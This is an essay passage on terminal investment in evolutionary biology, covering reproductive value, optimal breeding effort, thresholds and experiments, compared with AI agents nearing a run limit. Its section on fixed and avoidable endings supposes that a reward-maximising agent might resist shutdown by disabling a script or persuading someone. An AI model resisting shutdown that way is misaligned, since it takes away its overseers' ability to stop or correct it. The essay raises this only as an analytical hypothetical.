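# Terminal investment in animals nearing death, compared with the behaviour of AI agents facing a deadline

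## Terminal investment and the comparison with agents that face a deadline

Terminal investment is an increase in an animal's present breeding effort because it is likely to breed little or not at all in the future. The idea is part of life history theory, the branch of evolutionary biology that studies how living things divide limited time and energy between growth, survival and reproduction. It explains why birds that researchers have made to feel ill sometimes breed harder instead of saving their energy to recover and breed the next year. Researchers usually make the birds feel ill with an immune challenge, an injection or implant of non-living material, such as dead bacteria, that triggers an immune response without causing disease. Foo, Lagisz and colleagues (2023) recount in *The influence of immune challenges on the mean and variance* that vaccinated house sparrows were more likely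 to lay a replacement clutch. Female pied flycatchers also appear to have raised their breeding effort when they perceived a threat to their survival, according to a British Ornithologists' Union summary of work that Barreda and colleagues published in 2026.

*A dynamic threshold model for terminal investment*, by Duffield, Bowers and colleagues, describes the opposite, conventional expectation that an animal under threat should move resources out of breeding and into defence and repair, so that it lives to breed again. *Predicting the Future* (Gulyas and Powell, 2019) sums this up as "survive today, reproduce tomorrow", and biologists call it reproductive restraint. Whether restraint or terminal investment serves an animal better depends on how much of a future it has to protect. The same reasoning could also apply to a computer program trained to collect reward, since it has a limited time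 in which to collect it. Experiments can test whether such programs change their behaviour near an expected end, as life history theory predicts for animals.

### Effort, cost and reproductive value

Reproductive effort is the share of an animal's resources and risk-taking that goes into breeding now. The number of young is a poor measure of it. In *Optimal Reproductive Tactics*, Pianka gives the example of a fat female lizard that has just come through the winter. Her first clutch is large, but it may represent a smaller investment than the smaller clutches she lays later, when her reserves are low. Some researchers divide the weight of the reproductive tissue by body weight, which Pianka regards as a crude first approximation. He suggests that the best measure may be the effect of present breeding on later breeding.

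That effect is the cost of reproduction, the later survival or fertility that an animal loses by breeding now. In white Leghorn chickens, another of Pianka's examples, egg-laying falls off faster with age in birds that lay many eggs early in life. If breeding now did not reduce later survival or fertility, an animal would do best to breed as much as it could in every season.

Reproductive value is the number of offspring an animal can expect from now on, with each future season weighted by the animal's chance of surviving to it. An invented bird, for example, raises two young a year, has a one-in-two chance of surviving from each breeding season to the next, and never lives past its third season. At the start of its first season, its reproductive value is 3.5, the sum of 2 for the current brood, 1 for the second season (half of 2), and 0.5 for the third (a quarter of 2). Residual reproductive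 value leaves out the current attempt, so for this bird it is 1.5. It falls to 1 if the bird reaches its second season and to zero if it reaches its third.

Now suppose that working harder to feed the brood halves the bird's chance of surviving to the next season. A first-season bird that does the extra work loses an average of 0.75 future chicks, a second-season bird loses 0.5, and a third-season bird loses none. The anthropologist Gurven writes that the "diminishing shadow of the future" reduces what a parent gives up by reproducing.

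### From Fisher to Clutton-Brock

The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher introduced the concept of reproductive value in 1930 and applied it that year in a letter to *Nature*, *Mortality amongst Plants and Its Bearing on Natural Selection*. The ecologist E. J. Salisbury had argued that natural selection acts almost entirely on the young because most deaths occur among them. Fisher (1930) replied that individuals of different ages do not count equally, because they will not contribute equally to the ancestry of later generations. If one seed in 10 reaches a first stage of growth, one in 100 a second and one in 1,000 a third, then a plant at the third stage has the reproductive value of a thousand fresh seeds, and its death matters as much to selection as theirs. Reproductive value rises as an organism approaches breeding age. Terminal investment concerns the later decline, when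 an organism can expect fewer and fewer further offspring.

Fisher's book of the same year, *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, contains a financial version of the calculation. In a passage reproduced in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference* (Collins, 2013), Fisher treats the birth of a child as the loan of a life and the child's own offspring as repayments, which are worth less the later they arrive. The interest rate is the population's growth rate. If the population doubles every generation, a child born one generation later makes up half as large a share of it. (The invented bird lives in a population of constant size, so its later chicks are not discounted.) Fisher also raised the question that terminal investment answers. In words that Pianka quotes, he wrote that it would be instructive to know what circumstances would make it profitable to divert "a greater or lesser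 share of the available resources towards reproduction".

*George Christopher Williams*, a memoir by Stearns (2011), traces the whole programme of life history theory to a three-page letter that Williams, an American evolutionary biologist, published in *The American Naturalist* in 1966. In the letter, Williams separated current from residual reproductive value. This lets biologists ask how much a little more effort adds to the first and takes from the second, and expect selection to favour extra effort as long as the gain exceeds the loss. Williams also stated that maintaining the body is worthwhile to the extent that the body's survival matters for future reproduction. By this principle, an animal that will not breed again has nothing to gain from repair.

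The name came later, and Duffield and colleagues credit it to the zoologist Tim Clutton-Brock. He reviewed the literature in *Reproductive effort and terminal investment in iteroparous animals* (1984), using deer as the example. Gulyas and Powell note that the term at first described a rise in reproductive investment with age, towards the end of life. Biologists have since extended it to sudden threats such as infection, and some of them call the same thing fecundity compensation. The wider use has left it unclear what qualifies, so Gulyas and Powell set two conditions: the animal must face a high likelihood of death, and it must shift resources towards some of its offspring in a way that significantly reduces its own chances of survival and later breeding. The second condition will matter most in the comparison with AI agents, because it excludes a burst of activity that does the agent no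 later harm.

### Breeding once and breeding repeatedly

"Iteroparous" in Clutton-Brock's title means breeding repeatedly, as most vertebrates and perennial plants do. Semelparous organisms, such as Pacific salmon, annual plants and many insects, breed once and die. Pianka points out that the enormous effort a salmon puts into its single spawning may itself help to kill it. This can look like an extreme form of terminal investment, but in terminal investment the approach of death prompts the effort. *Senemorphism*, a paper on patterns of ageing, gives stronger evidence from other animals that breeding can bring on death. It describes semelparous mammals that mostly die about two weeks after reproducing, yet can live several times as long if something prevents them from breeding. In some octopuses the female dies within days of her eggs hatching, but if researchers remove her optic glands,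 she lives longer and resumes normal behaviour. Death in these species is at least partly a result of the breeding strategy, so it would be misleading to describe it as an external deadline to which the animal responds.

Duffield and colleagues relate whether animals breed once or repeatedly to the kind of threat their population faces. Where the threat to future breeding is high for every individual all the time, selection can establish breeding once as a fixed habit. Where danger varies by place and month, a flexible response such as terminal investment does better. Terminal investment requires a residual reproductive value that can still fall, which a salmon at its spawning ground no longer has. For a repeat breeder, there should be some level of threat at which the best response changes from restraint to terminal investment. Duffield and colleagues call this the terminal investment threshold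 and expect it to vary with the animal's age, condition and surroundings. Foo and colleagues reason that an older animal has less future reproduction to lose, so a smaller threat should be enough to trigger the change.

An animal can show terminal investment without knowing that it will die. "Investment" is a metaphor for a strategy shaped by selection. If ancestors that increased their effort in response to certain cues left more descendants than those whose effort stayed level, the response will have spread. Selection has no foresight either, a point that Stearns says Williams insisted on. Nor is the dying animal serving its species. Stearns relates that Williams took up the evolution of ageing after hearing the termite specialist Alfred Emerson lecture that organisms grow old and die to make room for successors, a view Williams found unacceptable. Selection can produce a link between a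 cue, such as an aroused immune system, and a change in behaviour. Because the cue can be misleading, an injection of dead bacteria may trigger the response in a bird whose life is in no danger.

### Agents, rewards and the claim

The corresponding terms for artificial agents come mostly from reinforcement learning, a way of training programs by trial and error. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. Its designers score the results with a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions from what it observes, to increase the total reward. Training often proceeds in episodes, which are runs with a beginning and an end, such as single games of chess. The horizon is how far into the future the agent's rewards count. Designers may also apply a discount factor, a number below one that reduces a reward's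 weight with each further step into the future. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 times as much as the same reward now. This resembles Fisher's interest on late repayments, except that a designer picks the number, whereas Fisher took it from the growth of a population. Hazard is the chance per unit of time that a life or a run ends. For the invented bird in its first two seasons, it was one half per year.

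Many current agents are built around a language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model can take into account only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. Developers turn the model into an agent by letting it issue commands, such as opening a file or running a program, and feeding the results back to it as text. The run ends when the agent finishes the task, when it reaches its limit on steps, time or tokens, or when someone shuts it down.

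In the comparison, reward corresponds to offspring, the policy to the inherited strategy, and training to selection. The claim is that an optimiser that expects to end soon stops giving up immediate gains for later ones. For example, an agent repairing software with two hundred steps left may do well to use twenty of them on automatic tests that will catch its later errors. With three steps left, the tests would take more steps than they could save, so the agent should hand in the best repair it has.

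The claim is false of agents that behave the same with three steps left as with two hundred, in tasks where early investment clearly brings later gains. If behaviour does change, but changes just as much after any alarming message, the nearness of the end is not the cause. Hurrying is also not enough if agents have to meet the standard that Gulyas and Powell set for animals, which requires the agent to give up something that would have been worth keeping in a longer run. A policy can respond only to what the agent observes, so if training never included a sign of how much time remained, the agent could not have learned from reward alone how to respond to one.

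The claim concerns the direction in which behaviour shifts, and animals and AI agents could shift in the same direction for different reasons. A language model, unlike a sparrow, can read that it has ten minutes left and write a plan for using them.

### Fixed and avoidable endings

How an animal or an agent should act near its end depends on whether that end is fixed or avoidable. A fixed ending comes at the same time whatever the animal or agent does, but it can delay or prevent an avoidable one. Duffield and colleagues describe snails that carry a castrating parasite and lay more eggs for a while before egg-laying stops altogether. If a snail cannot stop the parasite, its breeding life has a fixed ending (though the snail itself may live on), and it gains nothing by saving resources for later broods. This favours terminal investment. A bird with an infection that its immune system can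 clear may do better to breed less now, because putting resources into defence can let it breed in future seasons. Many real threats lie between the two, since defence improves the odds but does not guarantee success.

The difference between a fixed ending and an avoidable one is often sharper for agents. A game that stops after the hundredth move has a fixed ending, and the agent should neglect upkeep as that move approaches. A shutdown is avoidable if the agent could prevent it by disabling a script or talking someone out of it. If continued running would bring more reward, a reward-maximising agent may protect the run at the expense of its current task. An agent that resists shutdown is therefore a poor example of terminal investment. Its nearest animal counterpart is the bird that feeds its chicks less while it fights off an infection. If neglecting upkeep and protecting oneself both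 counted as support for the comparison, it would be impossible to refute, because almost any response to a threat would confirm it.

Some limits are partly fixed and partly avoidable. A token allowance fixes how much text an agent can produce, but an agent that writes tersely can, up to a point, put off the ending by fitting more steps into the same allowance.

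## The case that a shorter future calls for more effort now

An animal that will die soon anyway loses little by wearing itself out, and a short piece of algebra turns this into a prediction of how hard it should work. Let e stand for its reproductive effort this season, from 0 (no breeding) to 1 (everything it has). B(e) is the number of young it raises at that effort, and S(e) is its chance of surviving to the next season. V is the number of young it can expect from next season onwards if it does survive. Its fitness, counted as expected young from now on, is

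B(e) + S(e)V

The product S(e)V is the animal's residual reproductive value. More effort raises B and lowers S, so a little more is worthwhile as long as the young it adds outnumber the future young it puts at risk. The best effort lies where the two are equal:

B′(e) = −S′(e)V

Here B′(e) is the rate at which extra effort adds young, and −S′(e) is the rate at which it reduces survival (the minus sign is there because S falls as e rises). V appears only on the loss side. If V shrinks, the loss from each unit of effort shrinks too, but the effort adds as many young as before, so the animal should increase its effort further. If V is zero, the lost survival doesn't matter, and the animal should do whatever still adds young.

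Williams proposed in 1966 that choosing the effort that maximises reproductive value at each age also maximises fitness over the whole life. Schaffer (1974), in *Selection for Optimal Life Histories*, was among the theorists who proved it, and Charlesworth and León formulated the condition for the best effort two years later. Taylor (1991), in *Optimal Life Histories with Age Dependent Tradeoff Curves*, gives this history and explains that the result assumes effort in one season does not change any other season's trade-off between producing young and surviving. Parental care that lasts more than a year can break this assumption, because a new brood may lower the survival of the previous one.

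The argument also needs diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of effort adds fewer young than the last. Suppose that B = 2√e and S = 0.8(1 − e). An animal that does not breed has an 80% chance of reaching the next season, and one that puts in everything is certain to die. A quarter of full effort produces one chick and full effort produces two, so the second chick takes three times as much effort as the first. Then B′(e) is 1/√e, which falls as e rises, while the cost of effort stays at 0.8V. They are equal at

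e = 1/(0.8V)²

If 0.8V is less than 1, the formula gives more than full effort, and the animal should simply put in everything.

### Counting back from a known last season

V depends on how well the animal will do later, which depends on the effort it will make then. The way out is to start at the end. In the last season V is zero, so the best effort is 100% and the animal raises two young. In the season before, V is therefore 2, and the formula gives 1/1.6², or 39%. At that effort the animal raises 1.25 young and has a 49% chance of surviving to raise two more, which makes 2.225 in all. That figure is V for the season before, and so on backwards. (The same recursion underlies the Bellman equation, which a later section applies to artificial agents.)

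| Seasons left after this one | V | Best effort | Young this season | Chance of reaching the next season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 2.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 39% | 1.25 | 49% |
| 2 | 2.23 | 32% | 1.12 | 55% |
| 3 | 2.34 | 28% | 1.07 | 57% |
| Very many | 2.50 | 25% | 1.00 | 60% |

Most of the rise in effort comes in the last season. Effort increases by only 14 percentage points between the earliest seasons and the second-to-last, because an animal that may well die in any given year gains little from the prospect of seasons beyond the next one. In the last season, V drops from 2 to zero and effort increases by 61 points. Counting only chicks would show a much smaller jump, from 1.25 to 2.

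Biologists use computers to apply the same method to animals whose condition also varies. *Incorporating effects of age on energy dynamics predicts nonlinear maternal allocation patterns*, for example, describes a model of tsetse flies over up to 30 breeding cycles, in which a mother's best investment in each offspring depends on her energy reserves as well as her age.

The late rise depends on the trade-off staying much the same as the animal ages, not on the particular numbers. Taylor shows that, under this condition, remaining reproductive value should fall and the number of young should rise from one season to the next. The result also holds if age only scales survival up or down at every level of breeding, provided that any early improvement slows over time. If the shape of the trade-off changes too, Taylor concludes that very little follows about the number of young. For example, an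 old bird gains nothing from extra foraging trips if they no longer bring in extra food, however few seasons it has left.

### A constant hazard instead of a date

Few wild animals have a known last season. Suppose instead that there is no final date, but that every season carries the same danger, so that an animal that does not breed survives with probability s. The future then looks the same from every season, and V never changes. Putting the best effort back into the fitness formula gives V = sV + 1/(sV), so V is 1/√(s(1 − s)) and the best effort is

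e = (1 − s)/s

for any s of at least 0.5. At s = 0.8 this comes to 25%, the same as in the bottom row of the table, since a very distant end makes almost no difference. Effort is 11% at s = 0.9, 43% at 0.7, 67% at 0.6 and 100% at 0.5. Below that it stays at 100%, and the animal breeds once and dies.

Lowering s raises effort in two ways. It reduces V, and it leaves the animal with less survival to lose, because in this example breeding takes a fixed proportion of its chance of survival. Pianka concludes that, conversely, if predators become scarcer, the animal gains more from looking after its body and should put less into the current brood. Some dangers, however, make effort itself more harmful, as when a sick animal needs the same energy to fight an infection. These can reverse the prediction, as the next section explains.

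Effort therefore surges late when the end is known and stays steady when the hazard is constant, at a high level if the hazard is high. Modellers can avoid the surge by setting the end later than any animal will live. *Differential allocation of parental investment and the trade-off between size and number* simulates breeding females that have a 0.8 probability of surviving from one season to the next, and makes the hundredth season the last. No female lives that long, so terminal investment does not complicate the results.

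An animal whose risk of death is constant should show no rise in effort before it dies, because nothing distinguishes its last season from the others. Finding no rise among animals killed by accident therefore does not refute the theory. To test it, biologists would need to study animals that can detect that death is near, or animals whose risk of death has changed and that have some sign of the change.

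### When returns accelerate

The result changes if returns accelerate, so that each further unit of effort adds more young than the last. With 2e² in place of 2√e in the example, and V equal to 2, an animal that does not breed this season can expect 1.6 young, and one that goes all out can expect 2. At half effort it can expect only 1.3, with 0.5 now and 0.8 later. Half effort is the worst of the three options, so the animal should either wait or go all out.

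If a fatal bout of breeding will never yield more than two young, the animal has no reason to wait, since it would risk dying first for the same reward. If its chance of surviving each season's wait is 0.8, waiting pays only when the reward grows by more than a quarter each season, because 0.8 × 1.25 is 1. If that chance fell to 0.6, the reward would have to grow by more than two-thirds. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive the general rule that an organism should wait while the reward is growing faster than the discount rate, which in life histories is the death rate plus the growth rate of the population. The century plant, one of Pianka's examples, spends years growing before it suddenly flowers. For an organism like this, a shorter future brings the single bout forward instead of gradually raising effort.

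Tannira and Bettencourt show that linear returns also favour taking a reward all at once, and that only diminishing returns favour spreading it over time. Schaffer found the same division in a model with several age classes. If young, survival and growth all show diminishing returns, evolution leads to a single schedule of repeated breeding, whatever the starting point. If they all show accelerating returns, it usually leads to one huge breeding effort followed by death. More realistic curves, which accelerate in some places and flatten in others, can make both strategies stable, and accidents of history may then determine which one a species ends up with. Schaffer suggested the salmon genera *Salmo* and *Oncorhynchus* as a possible example of related fish that ended up with different strategies in this way.

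A shorter future raises effort smoothly only in animals whose effort brings diminishing returns. Where returns accelerate, effort should jump at some level of danger, with little sign beforehand.

### When the danger falls on the whole population

In V so far, a chick born next year has counted the same as a chick born now, which is correct only if the population's size is constant. Later chicks count for less in a growing population, as in Fisher's loan calculation, and for more in a shrinking one. A danger that strikes every animal also slows the population's growth, which makes later chicks count for more and can remove the reason for working harder now.

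The example needs one more number to show how. Let each chick have a 0.4 chance of living to breed the next year. The population then multiplies each year by

0.4 × 2√e + 0.8(1 − e)

This is largest at an effort of 25%, where it equals 1 and the population holds steady. If a predator then kills one animal in eight, chicks and adults alike, the 0.4 becomes 0.35 and the 0.8 becomes 0.7. Both terms shrink by an eighth, so the best effort is still 25%, although the population now falls by an eighth each year. The constant-hazard formula gave 43% for s = 0.7, but it assumed a population of constant size, so it does not apply here. An adult is less likely to live to produce later chicks, but those chicks count for more in a shrinking population, and the two effects cancel out.

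Wensink, Caswell and Baudisch (2016) prove in *The Rarity of Survival to Old Age Does Not Drive the Evolution* that adding a constant amount of mortality at every age lowers the population's growth rate by exactly that amount under every possible breeding schedule. The schedules therefore keep the same ranking, including which one is best.

de Vries, Galipaud and Kokko (2023), in *Extrinsic mortality and senescence*, illustrate the cancellation with an imaginary bat and mouse. Both produce five young at a time, but the bat has a 60% chance of surviving to each breeding attempt and the mouse only 20%. The ability to breed a second time raises the bat's lifetime output by 60% and the mouse's by 20%, so selection for a longer life looks much stronger in bats. Yet the bat population also grows three times as fast, which makes late young a worse investment by the same factor. In both species the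 ability to breed twice raises the growth rate by 17%.

### Crowding and the dispute over extrinsic mortality

Biologists have argued over this cancellation mainly in connection with ageing. In 1957 Williams predicted that animals whose adults die at a high rate should evolve to age faster. Later writers read this as a claim about extrinsic mortality, meaning deaths from outside causes that strike regardless of age. The reasoning is similar to that behind terminal investment, since an animal that is unlikely to be alive in ten years gains little from a body that would last that long.

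Moorad, Promislow and Silvertown (2019), in *Evolutionary Ecology of Senescence and a Reassessment of Williams’ ‘Extrinsic Mortality’ Hypothesis*, called the prediction wrong. They argued that only mortality that differs between ages can change selection on ageing, because the effects of lower survival and slower population growth otherwise cancel. Day and Abrams (2020), in *Density Dependence, Senescence, and Williams’ Hypothesis*, replied that this is true when a population grows without limit but need not be when crowding limits its growth, which biologists call density dependence. If extra deaths thin out a crowded population, the survivors do better, and the effect on selection depends on which survivors benefit and how.

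Day and Abrams illustrated the point with a hypothetical animal that lives for two years at most and divides its capacity for survival between its first winter and its second. Its fertility is 1 in the first year and 9 in the second. If the population grows without limit, the best share for the first winter is 60%, whatever the risk of death from outside causes. If crowding lowers fertility instead, the best share is about 56.2% when outside causes kill 10% of animals each winter, and about 56.9% when they kill 20%. The shift is in the direction Williams predicted, but it is small.

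The differences are larger in this section's example. Suppose the predator kills one animal in eight, and the population shrinks until the relief from crowding makes its size steady again. The first row shows what happens without that relief.

| What improves when the population thins out | Chick survival | Adult survival without breeding | Best effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.70 | 25% |
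| Survival of chicks and adults equally | 0.40 | 0.80 | 25% |
| Survival of chicks only | 0.46 | 0.70 | 43% |
| Survival of adults only | 0.35 | 0.86 | 17% |

If thinning helps chicks and adults equally, it cancels the predator's effect. If it helps only chicks, adults still face the higher danger in a population of constant size, so the constant-hazard result of 43% applies again. If it helps only adults, they end up safer than before the predator came and should work less. de Vries and colleagues found the same three outcomes for ageing when they simulated ten kinds of population regulation. Extra mortality made no difference if crowding reduced survival equally at all ages. It favoured fast-breeding animals that age if crowding reduced births or the recruitment of young, and slow breeders that do not age if crowding killed adults.

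Moorad and colleagues accept much of this arithmetic. They agree that selection moves as Williams predicted if fertility rises to make up for the extra deaths, but they deny that density dependence alone is enough. They also object to models that hold population size constant, because real populations rise and fall. The simulations weaken that objection, since several of the simulated populations repeatedly crashed and regrew and the three outcomes still appeared. Dańko, Burger and Kozlowski (2017), in *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories*, likewise say that the effect cancels in crowded populations only when density affects survival uniformly. No population can grow forever, so Day and Abrams have the stronger argument. Exact cancellation is a special case, though the direction of the effect is hard to predict without knowing how crowding works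 in the species.

Field evidence is mixed. De Vries and colleagues cite opossums that age more slowly on an island with few predators than on the mainland, but also guppies from streams with many predators that age more slowly than those from safer streams. Comparing a dangerous place with a safe one therefore provides only weak evidence for or against terminal investment, unless biologists know what limits the population in each.

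A threat to a single animal does not cancel in this way, because one sick bird has no noticeable effect on the growth of its population. Suppose a bird in the steady population falls ill, and its chance of surviving this one season without breeding drops from 0.8 to 0.5. Its neighbours are healthy, its chicks have the same prospects as before, and V is still 2.5 if it survives. Its best effort is 1/(0.5 × 2.5)², or 64%, compared with 25% for the others. Terminal investment theory is about this situation, which differs from the one de Vries and colleagues modelled, in which whole populations evolve and no individual adjusts to a cue.

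This argument holds only if the bird's chicks escape the danger. Wensink and colleagues point out that a threat that kills offspring as well as parents could equally be a reason to invest in the parent's own body. If the illness spread to the brood and cut the chicks' survival in the same proportion, from 0.4 to 0.25, the best effort would again be 25%.

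## The case that a threat to life calls for restraint

The calculation in which a sick bird's best effort rose from 25% to 64% assumed that work reduces a bird's chance of survival by the same proportion whether it is sick or well. But a sick bird needs energy to fight the infection, and every extra trip to feed its chicks uses some of that energy. Duffield and colleagues cite selection experiments that support this, in which breeding animals for either greater reproductive effort or greater resistance to infection reduced the other.

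An illness can shorten an animal's life expectancy, which favours terminal investment, but it can also make hard work more dangerous, which favours restraint.

### When damage limits life

As a theoretical challenge to terminal investment, Foo and colleagues cite a mathematical model by McNamara, Houston and colleagues (2009), in *Deterioration, death and the evolution of reproductive restraint in late life*. Many life history models describe an animal by its age, but this one uses its physiological condition, so two animals of the same age can have very different prospects, and an animal that wears itself out brings its own death closer.

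From this they derive a single quantity that an animal should maximise at every moment to make its whole life history the best possible. The quantity combines reproduction, the risk of death and changes in condition. In the earlier formula, B(e) + S(e)V, this amounts to letting V depend on how hard the animal works now. Extra effort then makes the animal less likely to survive and leaves it in worse condition if it does. McNamara and colleagues predict that "under broad conditions" animals should invest less in reproduction as they age.

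An example much simpler than their framework shows how this can happen. Suppose an animal's body can take a fixed total of damage from breeding before it fails. A season of full effort uses up the whole allowance, and a season at a quarter of full effort uses a quarter of it. The animal has a 0.8 chance of surviving outside dangers each season whatever it does, there is no final season, and effort e produces 2√e young, as before. Diminishing returns favour spreading the allowance over many seasons, but the animal may die before using what it has saved. The best plan makes the last bit of effort equally valuable in every season, after allowing for the chance of living that long. √e should therefore fall by a fifth each season, so the animal uses 36% of its remaining allowance every time. Its effort is 36% in the first season, 23% in the second, 15% in the third and 9% in the fourth.

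Suppose an infection destroys half the allowance before the first season. The best effort falls from the healthy animal's 36% to 18%. If a threat instead leaves the body intact but lowers the chance of surviving this one season to 0.6, the best effort rises to 50%. An infection that does both brings it to 25%, still below the healthy animal's level. The damaged animal should work harder than a healthy one only if its chance of surviving the season is below about 0.37.

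Foo and colleagues take the 2009 model to imply that most animals facing a threat to survival would gain more by reducing their reproductive effort than by increasing it. McNamara and colleagues framed their prediction in terms of ageing. It seems to apply to sudden threats only if they damage the body. For example, if a hard winter will kill half the birds in a wood however they behave, they have no reason to reduce their reproductive effort beforehand.

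The best effort also depends on how damage kills. In the example, damage is harmless until the allowance runs out. Suppose instead that there is no limit, but each further unit of damage multiplies the death rate by the same factor. If the animal breeds continuously, with the same diminishing returns, its best effort then rises in proportion to its death rate. A badly worn animal is likely to die soon anyway, so it has little time left to suffer from more wear.

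### Holding back or worn out

Even with a fixed allowance, it can be hard to say whether an animal is showing restraint. If the animal in the example knew it had only two seasons, it should spend 61% of its allowance in the first and 39% in the second. In its last season it would spend everything it had left and still do less than the year before. A biologist who counted feeding trips would report restraint, but one who could measure how much the animal was holding back would report terminal investment.

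Field biologists usually look at how effort changes with age. In *Contrasting Life Histories in Neighbouring Populations of a Large Mammal*, a study of Alpine chamois, Mason, Chirichella and colleagues (2011) write that effort should peak in the prime of life under restraint, but keep rising under terminal investment. However, effort may also decline late in life because old animals can no longer do more. McNamara and colleagues note that biologists had used such constraints to explain why the data did not match the predicted late rise. On their account, an old animal may hold back even though it could do more. *Residency Time as an Indicator of Reproductive Restraint in Male Burying Beetles* likewise describes restraint as a reduction in effort, in response to failing condition, that makes another chance to breed more likely.

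The two explanations predict the same curve, so distinguishing them requires an experiment that changes how hard animals work or what they can expect. *Experimentally increased brood size accelerates actuarial senescence and increases subsequent reproductive effort* reports one on wild jackdaws. Birds that raised enlarged broods died younger, yet they put more effort into breeding in later years. If they could survive only a fixed amount of damage, they should have reduced their effort. Their behaviour fits better with damage that raises the death rate. (The study presents the result as evidence of "reproductive restraint", but this refers to birds normally holding back early in life, when they still have many breeding seasons ahead.) Other species may differ from this one population, but the result shows that more damage need not lead to less effort.

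### From restraint to terminal investment

Duffield and colleagues place the terminal investment threshold at the point where an infection becomes too heavy to resist. While the infection is still light enough to clear, the animal should put more into its immune system and less into breeding. Past the threshold, it should switch fully to breeding.

The example for a single season from the previous section can produce such a switch. V stays at 2.5, and a healthy animal, with S = 0.8(1 − e), does best at an effort of 25%. Suppose that an illness raises the survival cost of effort by half, so that

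S = s(1 − 1.5e)

where s is the chance of surviving without breeding, and S never falls below zero. The best moderate effort is now 1/(1.5 × 2.5s)². At s = 0.8 this is one-ninth, or 11%. The table shows what happens as the illness also lowers s.

| State of the animal | s | Best effort | Young this season | Chance of reaching the next season | Total expected young |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.80 | 25% | 1.00 | 60% | 2.50 |
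| Ill | 0.80 | 11% | 0.67 | 67% | 2.33 |
| Ill | 0.70 | 15% | 0.76 | 55% | 2.13 |
| Ill | 0.65 | 17% | 0.82 | 49% | 2.04 |
| Ill | 0.60 | 100% | 2.00 | 0% | 2.00 |

The mildly ill animal is more likely than the healthy one to reach the next season, because it has cut its effort so much. As s falls, the best effort rises slowly but stays below the healthy level until s reaches about 0.63, where it jumps from 18% to 100%.

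The jump occurs because an animal's chance of survival can't fall below zero. Once effort reaches two-thirds, an ill animal is certain to die, so more effort can't reduce its survival any further and it should make the maximum effort. All-out effort always yields two young. A cautious animal produces more than that when s is above 0.63 and fewer when s is below it. At the switch point, half effort would yield only 1.8 young, fewer than either caution or all-out effort.

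This pattern requires both features of the illness. If the illness lowered s without changing the relative cost of effort, the best effort would rise smoothly from 25%, with no restraint at any stage. If it raised the cost of effort by half without lowering s, the animal would reduce its effort and never switch.

### What moves the switch point

Duffield and colleagues call their threshold dynamic because factors such as age can change it. In the example, an animal with only one more season to come has a V of 2 instead of 2.5, and it should put everything into reproducing now once s falls below 0.79, just under the healthy 0.8. An animal with a V of 3 should hold back until s is below 0.53.

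Poor condition can make restraint deeper but shorter. If the illness doubles the cost of effort instead of raising it by half, the best effort at s = 0.8 is only 6%, but the switch comes at s = 0.68. Evidence from hungry animals is hard to interpret. Duffield and colleagues mention katydids and tree crickets, whose males give females food when they mate. Females on a poor diet mate again sooner, which could be terminal investment or just a way to get food.

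Surroundings matter because they change what an animal would gain by breeding now. Captive zebra finches injected with a bacterial extract were lethargic when alone, but in a group with potential mates they were as active as birds that had not received the extract, even though their bodies responded to it similarly in both settings. Season may also matter. Young western mosquitofish put less into breeding as the season went on and older ones put in more, though Duffield and colleagues point out that experience could also explain the difference.

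Duffield and colleagues suggest that mammals are among the animals least likely to show terminal investment, because a sick mother can infect her young during pregnancy or nursing, and because the young need her long after birth, so an all-out effort that killed her would also lose the current brood. They also describe a model by Luu and Tate in which selection favours either terminal investment or maintenance of the body, depending on how much breeding reduces survival. When the disease is mild and breeding greatly reduces survival, both strategies can persist in the same population.

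### Whether any result could refute the threshold view

A theory that allows animals under threat to breed either less or more risks explaining any result, because researchers can say the threat was below the threshold if effort falls and above it if effort rises. Duffield and colleagues offer several further explanations for awkward results. When an experiment finds no terminal investment, the dose may have been too weak or the trait too inflexible to respond. In one experiment, female burying beetles injected with dead bacteria produced heavier broods whatever their age. This seems to contradict the idea that older animals switch sooner, but the dose may have been strong enough to push every age group over the threshold. There could even be "cryptic" terminal investment, in which a very sick animal breeds less than a healthy one but more than it would have without the strategy.

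Each of these is reasonable on its own, but together they mean that an experiment with one dose and one age group can hardly count against the theory. The title *Age, but not an immune challenge, triggers terminal investment*, for example, suggests evidence against the threshold view in Pacific field crickets, but a defender could reply that the challenge was too mild.

The better defence is to predict the order of responses before the experiment. Duffield, Hampton and colleagues (2018) did this in *Age-dependent variation in the terminal investment threshold in male crickets*, with one curve for young animals and one for old. As the threat grows, effort should fall until the threat reaches a threshold and then rise, and old animals should reach that threshold at a weaker threat than young ones. The prediction would fail if effort rose under a weak threat and fell under a stronger one, unless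 the animals had become too ill to breed, or if young animals switched at a weaker threat than old ones.

The threshold view and the damage allowance also lead to different predictions about age. In the damage example, an old animal and a young one facing the same outside danger should change their effort by the same proportion. If the threat also does both the same amount of damage, the old one should cut back more, because it has less allowance left. Under the threshold view, Duffield and colleagues expect the old animal to increase its effort first. In their crickets, old males called more at the highest doses while young males called less at every dose, which favours the threshold view.

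Foo and colleagues also predict that a threat of middling strength should make efforts more varied, even if the average hardly moves, because individuals have different thresholds and some will breed less while others breed more. For example, three healthy animals with V equal to 2, 2.5 and 3 have best efforts of 39%, 25% and 17%. If they catch the illness in the table and s falls to 0.7, their best efforts become 100%, 15% and 10%. Foo and colleagues add that the threat must be strong enough to produce a response but not so strong that it stops breeding altogether.

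Experiments could refute the threshold view by testing these predictions, but they would have to be fairly demanding. Biologists need to test several strengths of threat and rank them by something other than the animals' breeding, or the argument becomes circular. They also need animals of different ages, and doses that reach the threshold in at least some of them. If effort falls at every dose, a defender can always say that the switch would come at a higher one, because the theory does not specify the threshold in advance. To calculate it for a real bird, biologists would have to measure the bird's future prospects and how much more taxing its illness makes work.

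Live infections are also harder to interpret because they can reduce reproduction by harming the animal. Duffield and colleagues describe pea aphids that reproduced less after a low dose of a bacterium and more after higher doses, as the threshold view predicts. But they reproduced least after the highest dose, probably because the infection was killing them. A fall at the highest dose of dead bacteria would be much harder to explain that way.

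## Experiments that make healthy animals respond as if ill

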